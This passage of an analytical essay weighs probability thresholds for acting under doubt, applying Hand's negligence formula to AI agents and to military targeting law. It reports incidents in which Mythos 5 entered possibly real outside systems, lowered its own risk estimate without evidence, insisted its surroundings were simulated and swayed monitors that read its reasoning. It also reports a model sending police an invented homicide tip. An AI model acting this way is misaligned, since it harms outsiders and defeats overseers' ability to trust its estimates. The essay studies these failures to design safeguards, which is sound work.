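Suppose that pausing to ask costs an agent's user 1, and that going ahead would cost an outsider 100 if the system is real. The agent should pause when 1 < *p* × 100, which means whenever *p*, the chance that the system is real, exceeds 1%. The answer changes in proportion to the costs:

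| Cost of pausing | Loss to the outsider | Pause if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 60 | 100 | 60% |

The 1% limit is far stricter than a battlefield threshold. A system with a 75% floor may propose a target that has a 25% chance of being civilian, which is 25 times the risk allowed here. The reasoning is almost the same, since the military threshold formula requires about 99% certainty when given the values used here. The limits differ because waiting can do more harm on the battlefield. The rockets may kill someone that night if the drone crew holds fire, whereas the hidden information will still be there tomorrow if an agent stops in the middle of an exercise. There is also no military advantage to weigh in favour of continuing the exercise. An agent defending a hospital's network during an attack would be closer to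 the last row of the table, because stopping could also hurt patients.

At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outsider's system, and it answered 5%. Under the losses assumed above, going ahead had an expected loss of 5 and pausing had a loss of 1, so it should have stopped. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to "1 to 2%" or less, without any new evidence. In 56% of the cases where it had acknowledged some risk, it responded to the same question by stating that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

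Mythos 5 also argued that its next step was not the harmful one. Hand's formula would fail to catch this if an agent applied it one step at a time. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and only the last can hurt anyone. The loss from each of the first nineteen is zero, so the formula gives no reason to pause until the last step, when it may be hard to stop. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when the model took three more turns in between. An agent should therefore apply the test to the whole plan before starting, and again before any step it cannot undo.

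### Objections to the formula

Hand doubted that anyone could fill in the numbers in his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that the burden of care was the only one of the three factors ever open to a quantitative estimate, and often not even that. This is a smaller problem for an agent than it sounds, because a rough estimate can be enough. If the loss is between 100 and 10,000 times the burden of a pause, the threshold for pausing lies between 1% and 0.01%, and a 5% doubt exceeds it anywhere in that range.

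A more serious objection is that the formula treats the user and a stranger as if they were one person, although the user bears the burden of the pause and the stranger bears the loss. If a delay would cost the user 200, the formula lets the agent inflict a guaranteed loss of 100 on someone who never agreed to it. The legal scholar Richard Wright argued in 2003 that courts rarely apply the formula in this way, and that they give more weight to the safety of people on whom others impose a risk. Negligence law is also mainly about accidents, whereas deliberately entering a computer system without permission can be a crime however much time it saves. An agent therefore needs a fixed limit, as a targeting system needs a floor. If it is more likely than not that the owner has not agreed, the agent should stop, however much the user would lose by the delay.

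Pauses also add up. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and has more than 1% doubt about one in twenty of them would ask 500 questions a day, and its user would soon approve them without reading. Developers are under pressure to reduce these interruptions. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. It trained another without those exercises and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

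Many pauses do not require a person. If the instructions list the systems in scope, the agent can check the list in a fraction of a second. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have prevented the incidents.

### Agents that estimate their own risk

Hand's formula requires an unbiased estimate of *p*, the probability of harm, and an agent working towards a goal may not provide one. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a separate copy without the task put the figure at 66%. In replays, the model concluded three times out of four that it was in a simulation.

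This is more than poor calibration, because the error favours whatever the agent is already doing. Training may contribute, since many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. "This is a simulation" is often the right answer there, and a model may apply the same base rate in settings where it is wrong.

A separate estimator is an obvious remedy, but it must not read the agent's arguments. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The estimator also needs testing on genuine simulations, since one that classified everything as real would have appeared to perform very well in these incidents. An agent should be able to lower its estimate only when new evidence arrives, a rule that would have blocked the revision from 5% to 1 or 2%.

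An agent also needs a working way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit when its target became unreachable, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times. When the researchers replayed the internal model's run with a permitted way to quit, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. When the replays started later, at the point where the model was debating whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them.

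In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions less often, in 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Because this was true, the result is hard to interpret. The test cannot distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation from one that would also call the real internet fake.

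### Following the law and predicting what is reasonable

Sometimes an agent acts badly even though it knows its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. The company judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal impact. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

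According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. A longer list would have covered form submissions but still omitted something else. A reasonable person would know without a list that inventing a witness statement is wrong, and leaving the form blank would have done almost no harm.

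In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their users tell them to. This rule would supply the fixed limit that Hand's formula lacks. Agents would still need to estimate probabilities, because whether entering a system is illegal can depend on the same uncertain facts about ownership and permission.

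Early tests suggested that language models could learn vague legal standards. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), John Nay tested them on questions drawn from American court opinions about fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally for someone else. A model from 2020 got 27% right, and one from late 2022 got 78%.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), by law professor Yonathan Arbel, tests whether language models can predict what ordinary people find reasonable. Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of the human subjects, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced the main patterns. In the negligence experiment, the judgments of both people and models depended more on what others usually do than on costs and benefits, so Hand's formula poorly describes how jurors think.

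An agent could consult such a prediction before acting, but common practice is an unreliable guide where it is new or careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. He reasoned that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new equipment. A good prediction also helps only if something prompts the agent to make it in time. Opus 4.7, for example, could say that it had no permission, but only once someone asked.

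### Doubt in cyber operations during war

When armed forces attack computer systems in wartime, IHL applies again. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but its rule for objects is weaker. If the doubt is about an object normally used for civilian purposes, an attacker may conclude that it is making an effective contribution to military action only after "a careful assessment". The experts chose this wording because they disagreed about whether the Protocol's presumption for objects is customary law.

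If an enemy unit might be sending orders through a hospital's server, a careful assessment would cover who owns the server, what traffic passes through it and when anyone last checked. The manual gives no percentage, so a designer still has to find a threshold elsewhere. Opus 4.7's error would be just as easy to make here, because a matching name or network address is weak evidence of who is using a machine.

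The manual's rules on doubt also cover fewer harms than a civilian agent must avoid. They apply to attacks, which the manual defines by expected injury, death, damage or destruction, so copying files from a civilian's server would not normally count. Outside war, copying those files without permission is a harm. A company that adapts a military cyber tool to test its customers' networks would have to accept less risk and also make the tool check for more kinds of harm.

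## Who sets the threshold and who answers for it

By the time a drone crew sees that software has rated a truck 0.92, other people, whom the crew may never have met, have already made part of the decision. An engineer chose the photographs the software learned from, a ministry accepted a threshold of 0.9 when it bought the system, and a headquarters switched the system on in this district.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States once disagreed about how far down the ranks those duties reach. Switzerland joined the Protocol with a reservation that they bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, which it withdrew in 2005. Thresholds raise a different problem. An engineer who sets a threshold at 0.9, years before a war, is not planning any particular attack, but that choice determines which trucks a commander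 will be asked about.

The most workable reading is that commanders who use the software adopt its threshold as their own. They need to know which claim the threshold applies to, how often the system is wrong at that threshold, and under what conditions it was tested. A commander who cannot find this out has no reasonable basis for relying on the software.

A government makes many of the decisions about the threshold when it buys the system. A note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) for a 2026 meeting, places the legal review and the requirements for human involvement at that stage. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* warns that decisions on force can become increasingly removed, in time and space, from the people who experience it. Deciding early gives a ministry the advantage of months, test data and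 lawyers, but only the crew can see details such as a lit window. The ministry's threshold should therefore be a minimum that the crew can raise.

### Can a machine be reasonable?

The US *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the Geneva group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, says the same and adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A machine has no duties under these rules, so it cannot breach them, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

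Testers can still use the reasonable commander as a benchmark. They could give the same 200 recorded cases to the software and to a panel of competent officers, then count how often the software recommends something that no officer on the panel would accept. A good result is useful, but it doesn't make the software a reasonable commander. The software may have recognised the weapons trucks by a unit number painted on their doors, and may not do as well in a district where the trucks don't carry that number. The legal test also covers what a commander did to find out more, which a comparison of final answers does not measure.

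A search dog is a helpful comparison. The handler must know how often the dog is wrong and what confuses it. The handler also answers for acting on the dog's signal, and nobody asks whether the dog was reasonable.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This goes too far as a statement of law, since a state can be responsible for a weapon that its officers failed to control. The argument is much stronger when applied to blaming individuals, because an operator with one minute and a single screen may formally approve a strike without a real chance to reject it.

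### Should a machine meet a higher standard?

Existing law supports a stricter standard in many cases. It compares a commander with a reasonable one who has the same time and information, and someone setting a threshold in an office has far more of both than a lieutenant in an ambush. Soldiers may also act on weaker evidence when waiting could get them killed. Waiting with an unmanned system risks only equipment, unless the system is protecting people.

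The main objection to a very strict standard is that it could keep a worse alternative in use. Suppose soldiers misidentify 15 targets in 100 and a machine misidentifies eight. If the army requires five or fewer and so rejects the machine, soldiers will mistakenly attack seven more people in every 100 than the machine would have. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott took this reasoning further for civilian accidents in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argued that once computers are safer than people at a task, the law should judge people by what the computers achieve.

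The comparison holds only if the number of attacks stays the same. If the soldiers could attack 100 targets in a month and the machine makes 1,000 attacks possible, mistakes rise from 15 to 80, even though each attack is less likely to be a mistake. An army that wants credit for the lower error rate should therefore report both the rate and the total number of mistakes.

### A thousand strikes at 90% certainty

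One strike on a target that is 90% likely to be military may look reasonable, but a force that carries out 1,000 such strikes should expect about 100 mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is already 99% after 44 strikes.

| Certainty in each strike | Expected mistakes in 1,000 strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
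| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

A threshold of 90% would normally produce fewer than 100 mistakes per 1,000 targets, because many targets score above it. If the average score is 95%, there would be 50 mistakes. At the 90% accuracy reported for Lavender, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrong ones.

The expected number of mistakes does not depend on whether errors are independent, but the near-certainty of at least one mistake does. In an extreme case, the software has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it wrong about every target, and is otherwise perfect. The force should still expect 100 mistakes on average, but there is a 90% chance that it makes none. Whoever set the threshold could truthfully say that they did not expect any civilian to die, even though this system is more dangerous in the worst case than one whose errors are independent.

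### Recklessness and the ICC's stricter test

Suppose an official approved the 90% threshold knowing that about 100 of the next 1,000 strikes would hit civilians. Whether that could be a crime depends partly on the court.

The Yugoslavia tribunal required that an attack on civilians be "wilful". In paragraph 54 of the *Galić* judgment, the trial chamber held that this includes recklessness but not negligence, and it defined recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Read literally, that definition would cover every commander who fires despite some doubt, even though the law permits firing with some doubt. The definition makes sense only if the risk must also be unreasonable, as American criminal law expressly requires.

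In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić (2004), the tribunal's appeal judges set a further condition for people who order others to act. The person must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow. Knowing that there is some risk is not enough. A 10% chance of a mistake is not obviously substantial, and an honest mistake by the crew may not be a crime.

Article 30 of the ICC Statute is stricter. Unless another provision says otherwise, a person is criminally responsible for a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". One early ICC decision accepted a form of conscious risk-taking as enough, but later judges, including those in the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, have read the phrase as requiring virtual certainty.

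| | One strike at 90% | 1,000 strikes at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Hard to prove if the crew made the feasible checks | Arguable if the official knew of an easy way to avoid many of the mistakes |
| Article 30 (ICC) | Not met, since 10% is far from virtual certainty | Met for the claim that some civilians will die, but perhaps not for any particular attack |

The second column depends on what the official could have done. Suppose a second image, available within ten minutes, would have prevented 80 of the 100 mistakes. Requiring it for all 1,000 strikes would have meant about two hours of waiting for each mistake avoided. An official who knew this and refused to require the image looks reckless, while one who had already required every useful check does not, even though both knew that civilians would die.

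To convict the official of attacking civilians, prosecutors at the ICC would also have to prove that the official intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The official wanted to destroy the 900 or so trucks that carried weapons and would gladly have spared the other 100. A prosecutor could answer that, under article 30, knowing that a result is certain counts as intending it, but the official was certain only about the total, not about any particular truck. A conviction on the statistics alone therefore seems unlikely.

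### Judging each attack separately

Defenders of such a threshold can reply that the law judges attacks one at a time, and that every method of war has an error rate. A general who sends out 1,000 patrols knows that some soldier will shoot a civilian by mistake. Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, examined the civilian version of this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company that builds a skyscraper may be practically certain that a worker will die, but few people would say its managers knowingly killed someone.

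Treating the total as proof of intent would also reward forces for not measuring their error rates. A force that measures its rate knows that about 100 strikes will go wrong, while one that never checked can claim it hoped for none, so prosecutors would have better evidence against the more careful force.

States do not always treat attacks as isolated events, which weakens the reply. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. A state that adds up the gains from several connected strikes has little ground for refusing to add up the harm. This argument could cover a planned wave of strikes, but not a year of unrelated ones.

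The more important weakness is that errors are seldom spread evenly. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 trucks were towing water tanks, and 72 of the 100 mistakes were among them. The system was then right about 97% of the other trucks but only 40% of those with tanks. An investigation after the first few hundred strikes could have revealed this. From then on, anyone who approved a strike on a truck with a water tank because it was "90% certain" would have had reason to know that the number was false for such trucks, and could no longer defend the strike by arguing that every method has an error rate.

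### When no individual is guilty

A state can be responsible even if nobody had a guilty mind. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation if the case demands it. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of IHL that nobody intended, and proposed holding states liable for them. State liability would suit the 100 mistakes better than a criminal trial, but an injured family would still need a court that will hear its claim.

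Suing the manufacturer is difficult, at least in the United States. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies involved in making the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because they arose from combat.

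Outside combat, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives American contractors a defence if they followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers that only they knew about. A ministry that writes a threshold of 0.9 into a contract may therefore take over some of the manufacturer's liability, so it should insist on seeing the error rates first.

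### What current instruments require

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. It specifies no threshold or test method, but a reviewer can hardly judge a target-recognition system without test results. The outcome may also depend on the threshold, since a weapon that passes at 0.95 may fail at 0.6. The experts' 2025 draft would have states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. Lowering the threshold is such a change, even if it only takes a one-line edit to a settings file.

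Recommendation software may also need review under article 36. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this description could extend that review to sensors and analysis programs merely because they can supply information to an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether states intended this.

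The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and more testing if machine learning changes how a system operates. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no probability threshold or maximum error rate. It covers weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside it.

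The ICRC warned in a June 2026 FAQ that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. It published its detailed demands that August in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.) The ICRC supports testing in realistic and varied conditions and wants a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", as well as traceable and explainable. "Adequately" is a standard, so somebody still has to choose the number. The ICRC also still seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, under which no probability would be high enough to permit their use.

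In 2026, U.S. senators moved to restrict how the Defense Department develops and uses AI. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell concluded in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that important gaps remained in civilian protection. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn set out in *Questions for Congress* (2026) what legislators should ask defense officials about AI in targeting. A bill that required only human approval would leave the threshold to whoever configures the software. A law passed in December 2024 already requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but a list of approvals does not show a weapon's error rate.

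In their September report, the experts also call for "control and human judgment", though delegates disagreed about how much that phrase adds. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to attach the word "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard. Later that month, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

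The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal force is undecided, and any one state can block it. Løvold's account is openly critical, but the agreed wording supports its main point that states have not committed to binding rules.

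| Instrument | Stated threshold? | Testing? | Human judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICRC's 2026 position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Experts' draft of December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review conference decision of November 2026 | No | Left open | Left open |

### A record for every threshold

An armed force does not need to wait for a treaty to record its thresholds. This is what an entry for the weapons trucks might look like, with invented figures:

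| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | "This pickup truck is carrying weapons now" |
| Threshold | 0.90, for putting a truck forward to a commander; it does not authorise an attack |
| Set by | A named officer with authority over the strikes, on a stated date, with the written advice of a lawyer and a test engineer |
| Evidence | Of 310 test trucks rated 0.90 or higher, 291 carried weapons (94%, with a plausible range of 91 to 96%) |
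| Conditions | Daylight, one type of sensor, heights of 2,000 to 4,000 metres, one district, software version 4.2 |
| Mistakes expected | About six in every 100 trucks put forward, before any further check |
| Lapses | After 90 days; at once if any condition changes or if checks find six mistakes among 40 trucks |
| Who may change it | The crew may raise it; only the officer who set it, or a successor, may lower it, after new tests and a new legal review |

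The engineer should supply the evidence but not choose the threshold. Choosing 0.90 over 0.95 means accepting more mistaken attacks to hit more weapons trucks, and that decision belongs to someone who can answer for the attacks. With the line on expected mistakes, the officer signs for the total as well as the percentage. If the force plans to put forward 1,000 trucks, the officer should write "about 60" on that line.

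A lapsed threshold, like an expired target record, should stop the software from recommending any trucks as targets. When the responsible officer leaves, the successor should have to sign again, or the force will be using a number that nobody currently in post has examined. The software should never change the threshold, and it should store the value it used for each recommendation so that an investigator can tell whether someone lowered it shortly before.

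Officers may be afraid to sign because the record proves what they knew. The force can reduce that fear by treating an error rate that was measured, honestly recorded and acted on as evidence of care. It should also treat a missing record as a failure to take precautions, so that officers gain nothing by not measuring.
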